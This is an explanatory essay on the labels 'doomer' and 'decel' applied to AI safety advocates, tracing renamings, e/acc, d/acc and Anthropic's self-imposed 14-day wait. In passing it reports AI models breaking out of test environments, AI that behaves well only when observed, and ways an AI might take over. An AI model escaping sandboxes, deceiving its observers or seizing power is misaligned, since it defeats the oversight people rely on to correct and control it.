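# Should AI safety advocates rebrand to avoid being called "doomers" or "decels"?

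## What do "doomer" and "decel" mean, and who uses them?

AI safety advocates campaign or do research to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Most of them worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Developers train modern AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing their rules by hand, and they have no reliable way to ensure that the systems pursue the intended goals. Work on this problem is called AI alignment. Advocates fear that an AI pursuing an unintended goal could outsmart its makers and disempower humanity or kill everyone. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warned in a report carried by The Public's Radio that time to stop such a system is running out.

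Opponents often call AI safety advocates "doomers" or "decels" ("decel" is short for "decelerationist"). Both words cast the advocates as enemies of technology. Some advocates have concluded that the movement needs a new name, a more optimistic message or a more modest demand, while others want to keep calling for a halt to AI development as plainly as possible.

Few outsiders had reason to label AI safety advocates until ChatGPT brought them wider attention in late 2022. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, had turned to the risks of AI in 2005, and according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, wealthy entrepreneurs supported such work much as a financier might support the arts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop developing anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for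 at least six months. In May leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI".

### Effective accelerationism

By then an opposing movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), already existed. Its supporters want people to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates the movement's first known posts to May 31 and June 1, 2022, when a few Twitter users took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". One of them, who posted as "Beff Jezos", published a list of tenets on Substack on July 10 with another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

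The "accelerationism" in "effective accelerationism" comes from an older body of theory associated mainly with the British philosopher Nick Land. "Effective" is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work.

Verdon and Bayeslord held that fear of the future had captured the tech world and would leave it unable to produce anything worthwhile. In their view, people learn to handle a new technology by building it, so trying to avoid the risks first gets the order wrong. "Acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death," Verdon said. The July tenets went much further than most startup enthusiasts would, professing no special allegiance to biology as the carrier of intelligence. Safety advocates took that as indifference to human extinction, but Verdon's defenders reject that reading. Both founders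 also said they supported work on alignment. Bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering", and added that e/acc wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose."

Accelerationists also had a problem with tone. In a Twitter discussion in March 2023, the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders, "You are freaking people out," and warned that they were driving nonprofits to agitate for regulation.

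In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the best-known statement of this outlook, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, he argued in it that regulation had stalled and demoralized human ingenuity, and named the Beff Jezos account a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. The manifesto defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", as quoted in Metcalf's *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (2025). In an interview about Donald Trump's election, the writer Nadia Asparouhova told Marketplace that the e/acc label had probably peaked the year before, because the confidence behind it had spread through the whole industry.

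### What the words cover

"Decel" is an e/acc term that at first had no special connection with AI safety. The New Atlantis describes a decel as anyone with a passive, overly cautious approach to the future, typically an employee of a large tech company who chases promotions instead of making history. The meaning narrowed as the word spread. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* blog post of July 29, 2024, defines a decel as someone who expects AI and other fast-moving technologies to cause very serious problems and thinks that progress "should be deliberately slowed down". Its example comes from a TechCrunch article of November 20, 2023, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. TechCrunch counted Elon Musk, who had founded an AI company that summer, among the decels because he signed the March letter, but remarked that decels "are still in favor of building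 new AI tech".

In the 2000s, "doomer" meant someone who expected dwindling oil supplies to bring down industrial society, and in 2018 it became the name of an internet cartoon of a despondent young man. By 2023 it was common in writing about AI, and not only as an insult. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, an essay about a debate on whether AI poses an existential threat, uses "AI Doomer" simply as the name for the side that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended. Prospect used "doomers" in much the same way for the members of OpenAI's board who believed that AI could destroy humanity. In September 2026, eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* still used the word as a category in its guide to the "warring camps", which also includes "a cautious middle". Some advocates dislike the word even when people use it politely.

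One reason is that "doomer" covers beliefs that call for very different replies. A person may think extinction is plausible enough to act on. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance of extinction this decade at over 10 percent. Someone with an estimate near that figure still expects humanity to survive, and wants precautions because of what is at stake. Another person may think extinction is very likely. Soares's book title expresses that belief with a condition: everyone dies *if* anyone builds it. Or a person may think extinction is inevitable, which is what "doom" suggests in ordinary English. Someone who believed that would have no reason to campaign for anything, so the meaning most strangers will hear first is the one that fits active campaigners worst. A few people in the field try to reserve the word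 for those who consider alignment close to impossible, and call the less pessimistic "worriers", but that usage has not caught on outside the field.

"Doomer" describes a belief and "decel" a policy, so one label can fit a person without the other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI could wipe out humanity and runs a company that builds it. Someone else might want AI slowed to protect jobs and never think about extinction. Online arguments mostly ignore these distinctions. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* complains that discussion gets flattened into "doomers vs everyone else", leaving no short way to ask for more guardrails without seeming to demand a government lockdown of research. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, also describes a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two opposing sides.

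### From Twitter to the White House

The hostility reached the US government early in Trump's second term. In February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In October, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in pursuit of regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that favor one's own company. Anthropic disputed this. The next month, Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for hostility to AI. Fortune (2025) traced that money largely to effective altruists, but noted that some of their organizations push for heavy regulation or pauses, while the funder Open Philanthropy took a more technical approach and paid for alignment research. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Sacks calls the whole network the "Doomer Industrial Complex", considers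 it well funded, and counts people who served under President Biden among its members.

The quarrel became national on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Coxon had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. Both companies, Coxon wrote, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Readers were already primed for the warning, since both companies had announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit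 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

Critics soon called Coxon a "doomer", but Coxon did not treat disaster as certain in the thread. Coxon was "optimistic about the potential for coordination" and thought recent accidents had made agreements between US labs more achievable.

That weekend Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman backed it. Trump responded on Monday, September 14, with a post calling the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He also claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In another post, he mocked the idea that robots "will be marching into our Cities" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang, head of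 the chipmaker Nvidia, during an onstage interview and told the audience over the speaker that the robots would not be taking over.

"Hoax" is a more serious charge than "doomer" because it accuses someone of lying, not just of being sincerely mistaken. Basu connects the change to a claim already popular among Trump's allies in Silicon Valley that someone had manufactured the panic. Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast had suggested that it was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

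Trump also objected that constraints on AI could let China overtake the United States. According to ABC News, he said of the supposed conspiracy that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

### Who drove the backlash

Johnston (2026), an ally of the advocates, made the most detailed attempt to find out who was attacking them that September. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. It sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and attacking METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. All nine had existed for some time but spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

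Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for the industry. Johnston names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and the advocacy groups Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, among others. The White House shared a Pentagon account's demand for "Americanism, not effective altruism". But some heavy posters had no known industry ties, including a few on the left who regard fear of AI as industry hype.

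The timing is convincing, but the suggestion of a coordinated campaign is much less so. Johnston chose the accounts because they were pushing these attacks, so the numbers can't be used to estimate what share of all criticism comes from people with a financial interest. More than 100 million people had just seen Coxon's thread, so a burst of replies would be expected with or without a plan. The nine categories also aren't all smears. One is the argument that existing liability law can do the job of new regulation, which is an ordinary policy position.

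Johnston is also a party to the dispute. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, introduces him on its podcast as executive director of the Midas Project, a watchdog that OpenAI has subpoenaed. The Midas Project lists the newsletter that ran the analysis among its initiatives. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings, and claims only that the accusation of a paid campaign applies to both sides. The other side has published exposés too, such as The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, which alleges that effective altruists built Humans First, a group with prominent conservative supporters, as a fake grassroots movement.

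### The critics' case

Who funds the critics doesn't affect whether they are right, and their argument is serious. If AI can find cures and make energy and goods cheap, people will die or stay poor each year it is delayed. Andreessen's manifesto calls a death that AI would have prevented a form of murder. One can reject that description and still accept that exaggerating the danger also leads to deaths, though less visible ones. The critics add that engineers learn to make things safe through use. The New Atlantis found it odd that technologists should turn cautious "before any demonstrable harm has been done". That was a fair observation at the time, but the break-ins of summer 2026 have since weakened it.

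Audits, licenses and mandatory tests cost a startup nearly as much as they cost a large company, and the startup has far less money to pay for them. Strict rules could therefore leave the market to a few large companies, including some that are asking for oversight. Sacks's charge against Anthropic rests on this reasoning. Trump, by contrast, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two charges conflict, since the same rules can hardly both enrich Anthropic and ruin it. The worry about regulatory capture is still a good reason to write rules that spare small developers, but it has little bearing on how dangerous AI is. It also doesn't fit Coxon well, since he left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala,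 2026).

People other than accelerationists also use "decel". The 404 Media article applies it to Trump, whom Basu calls an AI accelerationist "from the start". Techmeme's *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"* gives the reasons as a brain drain and tariffs that hurt tech companies. A person can evidently be called a decel without holding any opinion on the risks of AI.

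### Three things "rebrand" can mean

An advocate who wants to escape these labels has three courses open, and "rebrand" can refer to any of them.

Renaming changes the name of a group or field but not its views or demands. Reframing also keeps the demands but presents them differently, for example as part of a generally pro-technology outlook.

Changing the demand means asking for a different policy. Coxon's thread mentions two policies that are easy to confuse. The agreements between US labs would bring about pacing, which slows the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The other policy, "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", is a pause, which halts improvement for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. An advocate who gives up the ban and settles for pacing is asking companies and governments for less, whatever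 the movement calls itself. Changing the demand is the only one of the three that gives critics of delay less to object to.

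## What other names have been tried, and did they help?

Renaming is the easiest of these options, and the field has tried it several times. In the 2000s, people who worried about superintelligence spoke of "Friendly AI", meaning AI with lasting goodwill toward humans. "AI safety" took over around 2015, then "AI alignment", and by early 2023 Yudkowsky was suggesting "AI notkilleveryoneism". Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. Nobody tested these changes in a controlled trial, so the evidence is what happened to each name afterwards.

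### "AI safety"

The people who settled on "AI safety" mostly cared about existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably irreversible. Most AI researchers did not take that worry seriously. A name that also covered ordinary reliability problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, made the field more respectable and easier to join. The name helped in that sense, and some researchers who would never describe their work as "existential safety" now call themselves AI safety researchers.

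Because "safety" is a broad term, it also took on other meanings. Online platforms already used "trust and safety" for removing pornography and racist abuse. When companies released chatbots, "safety" came to include stopping them from producing such material, and early safety work on language models also targeted racial and gender bias. People who disliked those restrictions saw AI safety advocates as censors.

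Even experts have confused AI safety with AI ethics, a separate field that studies unfairness and other harms that AI systems already cause. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing who had just taken a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought the two terms were more or less synonymous, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Legislators who have only a few minutes for the subject will probably confuse the terms too.

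Some alignment researchers had a different complaint, that "safety" misdescribes the goal. It suggests that one should never take a risk, or that building a harmless but useless AI would count as success. Like engineers, these researchers didn't treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else. They were willing to call a powerful AI "safe" if deploying it carried no more than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. They chose this alarming threshold because they thought anyone who could get a very powerful system to that point would have solved most of the problem and could soon push the risk far lower. They also wanted humanity to build superintelligence eventually. The name therefore misrepresented them by making them sound afraid of all risk, and it invited the charge that critics now make with "decel".

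The name "AI safety" has stayed in use despite these complaints. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) collects definitions of the field, many of which still focus on catastrophe. It cites a study of the community that found practitioners were generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events" caused by machine learning. Wikipedia's article opens with accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. The name has both a broad and a narrow meaning, and listeners often can't tell which one a speaker means.

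### "AI alignment"

"Alignment" was supposed to be more exact, because it named only the technical problem of giving an AI the intended goals. Yudkowsky was using the term by 2016, and by 2021 it had overtaken "AI safety" as the name for technical work on existential risk.

People who were there disagree about whether "alignment" was a rebrand. Some remember that the community needed a replacement for "AI safety", which it had let become too diluted. Others remember "alignment" as the name of a research problem that gradually came to describe everyone who worked on it. The term's scope was unsettled from the start. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, used it narrowly to mean getting an AI to try to do what its operators want, and later switched to "intent alignment" because others meant something wider.

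The AI industry then adopted the word "alignment" and changed its meaning. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* traces the change to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3's developers had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it didn't follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a short list of fruits with their translations and leave the last one blank for the model to fill in. Alignment techniques turned the model into a product that answers plain requests. Researchers who had dismissed the alignment problem as nonsense now worked on it every day, but by "alignment" they meant getting language models to do what we want. The older meaning was getting an AI to *want* to do what we want. An AI that behaves well only because it is being observed does what we want without wanting to, and the original researchers feared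 that case most.

The new usage hurts advocates. When a company calls its latest model well aligned, it usually means the model seems well behaved to its own staff. That leaves what the same essay calls the "assurance problem" of finding out whether one has really succeeded. The essay also points out that solving alignment in the technical sense would not settle whose values the AI serves. All the confusions it lists make the situation look better than it is. Diluting "alignment" is therefore worse than diluting "AI safety", which only made advocates hard to identify, because AI companies can now reassure people by calling their models "aligned". Some researchers now even say they do alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff", so people can also use the word to distance themselves from the original worry.

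### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Yudkowsky's answer was "AI notkilleveryoneism", a deliberately clumsy name that nobody else would want. He complained that "AI safety" had come to mean "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". One critic pointed out at the time that most people call those topics AI ethics. A researcher who studies biased hiring software can comfortably call that work AI safety, and a company that trains a polite chatbot can say it does alignment, but they would probably not describe their work as AI notkilleveryoneism.

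The only dated account of the coinage, legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism*, reposts dictionary data from Wiktionary and gives the year as 2023. If that is right, the term was coined very early in the year, because in the first days of March the blogger Zvi, in *AI #3*, was already running a regular feature on "Bad NotKillEveryoneism Takes" and did not explain the term. Later that month, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2023) referred to an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The old name in parentheses suggests that the writer thought some readers might not understand the new one.

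The name was hard for others to borrow, but few of the people it described adopted it. It is long and sounds like a joke, which makes it hard to use in a grant application or a Senate hearing. One supporter wanted to rename the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, along these lines, but only if someone could find a version that was easy to say, and the forum has kept its original name. People now use the term mostly as a private joke with a serious point, as in *Language and my frustration continue in our RSI*, a post addressed to "AI-not-kill-everyone-ists" that then explains who they are.

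Some people who take the danger seriously also object that "AI notkilleveryoneism" misstates their main fear. They expect that an AI that seized power would probably leave some humans alive. It might care about people very slightly, in the way that humans who conquered an alien species would probably not exterminate every last one, or it might spare them as part of a bargain. One critic who argued this way put the chance of literally everyone dying at under 50 percent even after a takeover, but still saw a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths. The critic compared the name to calling efforts to limit Vladimir Putin's power "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism". Putin could conceivably kill everyone in the US, but that isn't the main reason people want to limit his power.

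A defender can fairly reply that the name describes an outcome to prevent, not its probability. But Yudkowsky himself has mentioned odd exceptions, such as an AI that stores people and sells them to aliens a billion years later. Advocates who use the blunt name can expect someone to ask whether they mean it literally. Those who don't mean it literally would have been better off saying "takeover" or "catastrophe" from the start.

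### Landau-Taylor's account

The best-known account of this history is *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), which is critical of the advocates. According to Landau-Taylor, advocates had the most sophisticated arguments and the most eminent endorsements of anyone opposed to AI, so groups with smaller worries, such as misinformation and algorithmic bias, called their own causes "AI safety" to share in that authority. Advocates did not want a public fight over the name, so they switched to "AI alignment", then lost that name to outsiders too. "Notkilleveryoneism" never caught on. Landau-Taylor uses "AI Doomers", a name coined by opponents, because it is the only one most people understand, and apologizes for its rudeness.

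When the essay reached LessWrong, a forum where many advocates write, several readers rejected parts of its argument. One denied that the coalition had abandoned "AI safety" and rebranded itself. Others objected to the idea of a single coalition with a single strategy. The history of the names supports them on some points. Advocates had broadened "AI safety" themselves to gain acceptance, so outsiders did not simply steal it. "Alignment" spread because the industry needed the techniques, which had little to do with campaigners against bias. The people who supposedly gave up both names still use them. But Landau-Taylor is right that no name exists that the whole group accepts and outsiders recognize.

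Names are a small part of the essay. Landau-Taylor mainly argues that advocates have sped up the technology they fear by persuading powerful people that it matters, and no new name could answer that charge. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and OpenAI's founders drew on Yudkowsky's arguments. Landau-Taylor expects the US government to build superintelligence for the military if advocates now convince it that the technology is possible and decisive. He also doubts that delay would help, since American institutions seem to be getting worse at handling hard problems.

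Readers replied that delay is mostly meant to give technical research time to catch up, and that this research accumulates even while governments decline. Some added that many policy groups want transparency or safety research rather than a slowdown. The military objection troubled readers more, and a few said they had made it themselves. That objection is a reason to think hard about what advocates tell governments, whatever name the advocates use.

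### Can anyone replace "doomer"?

By 2023 some people inside the field were calling colleagues "doomers" without meaning any harm, and advocates argued on their own forums about whether to stop. The first argument against the word was that it makes a belief sound like an identity. A person who says "Given the evidence, I expect this to go badly" can easily revise that view, but "I'm a doomer" sounds like membership in a group. The label also divides people into doomers and non-doomers, who begin to defend their side instead of weighing arguments. Paul Graham, the programmer and investor, had written years earlier that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity.

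Another reason was that outsiders had applied the word, often with contempt, and it sounded like "boomer", already an insult. Even a speaker who means it kindly can't control how it sounds to someone who has mostly heard it used mockingly. Insiders also disagreed about its meaning. One opponent of the word had assumed it meant someone who put the chance of doom above about 80 percent, then asked around at a party and got several different definitions.

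The proposed remedy was to describe the belief, with phrases such as "people who assign 80+% to doom". Such phrases are long, but that might be an advantage if it pushes people to discuss arguments instead of each other. When a short label was needed, the suggestions were "AI pessimist" for someone who thinks a bad outcome quite likely and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks it likely enough to worry about.

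Critics reasonably replied that a movement spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political program will get a short name from somebody. One critic described being corrected for saying "AI safety", which supposedly now meant other people, and scolded for saying "doomer". The critic chose to be rude rather than inaccurate, but promised to switch if the group agreed on a name. "AI pessimist" would also cover the wrong people, such as the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are very pessimistic about AI but harshly critical of the idea that it will cause extinction. And if the name caught on, others could take it over as they had taken over "AI safety".

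Others doubted that the word mattered much. If social media rewards people for mocking the other side in front of their followers, they will find a word to do it with. Some critics thought advocates had started the name-calling with "AI risk deniers". A label can also stop being an insult. Members of the rationalist community, from which much of the field came, put up with "rats", and some use it cheerfully. At a few organizations in Berkeley, "doomer" was already a plain description, according to people who worked around them. But that happened among colleagues who knew what the speaker believed, and a voter who hears the word on the news lacks that context.

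Later suggestions fared no better. Nevin Freeman looked for a replacement and chose "AI prepper", which suggests someone stocking a bunker instead of someone predicting the end. Someone else preferred "strategist" or "risk mitigator", but neither term identifies the risk. "Optimist" is no clearer, since it could describe both an advocate who believes a treaty against superintelligence is achievable and someone who expects AI to replace humanity and welcomes that.

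The long description is still the best choice for a journalist or critic who wants to be fair, because it takes only a few more words to make clear what the person believes. The debate mostly showed that the movement can choose its own name, but nobody found a way to make opponents use it.

### Institutes and summits

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and in February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which addressed the suspicion that "safety" meant censorship. The announcement came three days after Vance had dismissed safety worries in Paris.

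Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and it mostly didn't. Both before and after the renaming, its staff tested advanced models for dangerous biological and cyber skills, tried to break their safeguards, and studied whether they could act on their own. A new team on criminal misuse began working with the Home Office. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, which is close to the original meaning of "AI safety".

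People in the field had already argued over the name "security", which its supporters thought more prestigious than "safety". A skeptic replied that boat security keeps thieves from stealing the boat, while boat safety keeps passengers from falling overboard, and that AI alignment is more like boat safety. Supporters answered that with advanced AI the boat itself is thinking, so the adversary is already aboard. That is a good argument for specialists, but most people who hear "AI security" will still think of hackers, and an institute with that name could drop its work on loss of control without anyone noticing a contradiction.

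The American renaming changed the office's mission more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The old institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models and had tested some of them with its British counterpart before release. The new center kept voluntary agreements with companies and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But it also took on the job of opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, which made an office founded for safety partly an advocate for the industry it tests. It was also to look for security flaws and foreign influence in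 rival countries' AI. One of its first big published evaluations, in September 2025, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security.

The international summits changed more than either institute. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, and the countries there, including the United States and China, warned of "catastrophic" harm in a joint declaration. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much of the program to jobs, innovation and AI in the public interest. India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and focused it on economic development and wider access to the technology. Each host had its own reasons, and poorer countries have good grounds to want benefits from AI as well as protection against it. Still, extinction went from the main item to one topic among many as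 "safety" disappeared from the title. In December 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes also dropped the word, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The British institute is the best example of a renaming that preserved the work. It had advantages that a movement lacks: a budget, a staff already doing the research, and a minister who said publicly which topics it would and would not cover. It is hard to tell how much the new name contributed, because the government narrowed the institute's remit in the same announcement.

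## Does a pro-technology message help, or does it blur the warning?

New names have not stopped critics from accusing AI safety advocates of hating technology, so some advocates answer the charge directly by saying how much technology they support. They range from people who want to stop superintelligence everywhere to people who run companies that may build it.

A recent promise by Anthropic illustrates the differences. In November 2026 the company said it would wait 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier of capabilities for research meant to make later models more capable, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). During the wait, Anthropic can still use the new model for other work, such as safety research. The promise responds to worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their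 successors, perhaps faster than people can understand or control the results.

### Superintelligence as an exception

Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" in *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They champion nuclear energy, enhancing human intelligence, and cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope that future medicine can revive them). They also support human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. They admit that some of these positions are unpopular with their expected readers, and say they list them to be honest, not to win favor. Their candor makes the list more believable than a general statement about loving progress, though cryonics probably won't reassure a voter who already finds the advocates strange.

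Yudkowsky and Soares treat AI differently because of the scope of the risk. They see a moral difference between gambling with one's own life and gambling with the lives of one's customers, but they would let customers volunteer if they understood the dangers. They would also accept some harm to bystanders who have not volunteered. In London, for example, burning coal caused a lot of lung cancer while the country industrialized and living standards rose, and they think the world was better off for it. A superintelligence, however, would put the entire human species at risk, and they consider the field so immature that the odds of winning the gamble are awful.

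The coal example shows that Yudkowsky and Soares don't demand zero risk, or even the consent of everyone affected. Extinction is different because no survivors would remain to enjoy the benefits or correct the mistake, whereas a civilization that waits can still get the benefits later. But the deaths that accelerationists blame on delay would be real, so the argument from scope works only if the risk is large enough to justify them. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about customers, bystanders and coal, and still want to build superintelligence quickly.

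Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide. Judging from their argument, they would think very little of Anthropic's 14-day wait, since it delays the risk slightly and leaves the same people exposed to it.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also treats AI as an exception, but says more about what people should build. In his 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he argues that delaying technology usually does great harm, but that AI is different enough to deserve unique care. He proposes "d/acc", a play on "e/acc" in which the "d" could stand for defensive, decentralization or differential.

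Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, and Buterin favors those that make defense easier than attack. "Decentralized and democratic" means that the defenses should not hand control to a small elite, because that elite may itself be the danger.

Most of the technologies on Buterin's list are much less glamorous than superintelligence. He wants better indoor air, open-source vaccines, and pocket devices that could detect a new virus in a single breath. He wants more secure software, including formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program behaves as intended. To help people judge information, he recommends prediction markets and Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. He thinks an AI might take over by hacking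 computers, releasing an engineered plague or manipulating people, and these defenses match those threats.

AI safety advocates objected that superintelligence might be only a few years away, which would leave too little time to build the defenses. Buterin found this objection especially compelling, so in 2025 he added two ways to restrain AI. The first is legal liability, mostly for people who use AI but also for companies that develop or offer it. He also suggests holding owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment, to give them a reason to secure it.

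If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical time. Industrial AI chips could require weekly approval from three international bodies. The approval would cover every chip or none, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its military. Buterin calls this a "soft pause", though it would be far more drastic than most laws that critics already call "decel". He regards both liability and the pause as temporary measures, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

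From a d/acc point of view, the 14-day wait would be most useful if Anthropic let defenders use the new model during that time to find and repair security holes. A likely complaint is that one company has imposed the wait on itself and can drop it, whereas Buterin wants any limits to bind everyone equally. Both points are inferences from Buterin's principles.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) clearly opposes racing, even under a plan in which safety-minded companies build the most powerful AI first, pause at the last moment to make it safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. The blogger Scott Alexander had wanted to keep that plan available. Buterin thinks it amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic plans to win the race, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and can be trusted with dangerous technology.

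### Progress studies

Writers in progress studies, who examine what causes scientific, technological and economic progress, offer a broader defense of caution. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, argues that safety is part of progress. Industrial societies became richer and also made factories, medicines and travel less deadly, and both took deliberate work. On this view, an alignment researcher contributes to progress as much as an engineer who makes a model faster.

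The history of factory safety is useful to advocates, but it doesn't settle what to do about superintelligence. Engineers made many older technologies safer by studying accidents, but advocates fear an accident that nobody would survive to study. Crawford wants people to anticipate dangers. People disagree about whether anticipation and ordinary engineering will be enough for superintelligence, and a good record with factories is only weak evidence that they will.

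Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, is more worried. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he praised Buterin for combining ideas that people often treat as opposites, such as slowing down and going faster. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he described a personal crisis over whether to work on technology at all. He had considered becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book about neural networks offline.

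Nielsen mainly fears that science will discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage, such as an easy way to make a deadly pandemic. Whether a discovery is ruinous depends partly on which defenses already exist, which supports Buterin's emphasis on developing defenses first. But Nielsen also thinks some recipes might be almost impossible to defend against. The only protection then would be to suppress the research that leads to them, so even a wise optimist may sometimes have to support a ban.

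Nielsen disagrees with many AI safety advocates about alignment. He argues that a superintelligence that obeyed its user perfectly could still do enormous harm if the user were a dictator or a doomsday cult. He thinks the basic problem is how much power the technology confers, whether people or machines control it. Brain implants and intelligence enhancement, he adds, might help against a rogue AI but could also create new opportunities for misuse. This is a serious challenge to the other optimists, since Yudkowsky and Soares support intelligence enhancement and Buterin hopes that humans will eventually merge closely with their machines.

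Crawford's approach would make it easy to present the 14-day wait as normal engineering, like checking a new component before relying on it. Nielsen's approach would raise the question of what people could do with the model afterwards, even if it proved perfectly obedient in the checks. Both points are inferences from the two writers' general views.

### Anthropic's optimism

Anthropic's leaders have the most complicated position, because they warn about a technology they also sell. In an October 2025 speech, published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), co-founder Jack Clark compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes or a lampshade, but Clark said we find "true creatures" when we do the same with AI.

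In his essay, Clark calls himself a technological optimist and also "deeply afraid". By an optimist he means someone who expects powerful AI to be possible and perhaps to arrive soon, so even a person who expects it to kill everyone could fit the definition. Clark hopes that people can align AI, but he says success isn't certain. He asked the public to force companies to publish data about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, which is a demand for transparency rather than a slowdown. Sacks was responding to this essay when he accused Clark of fear-mongering.

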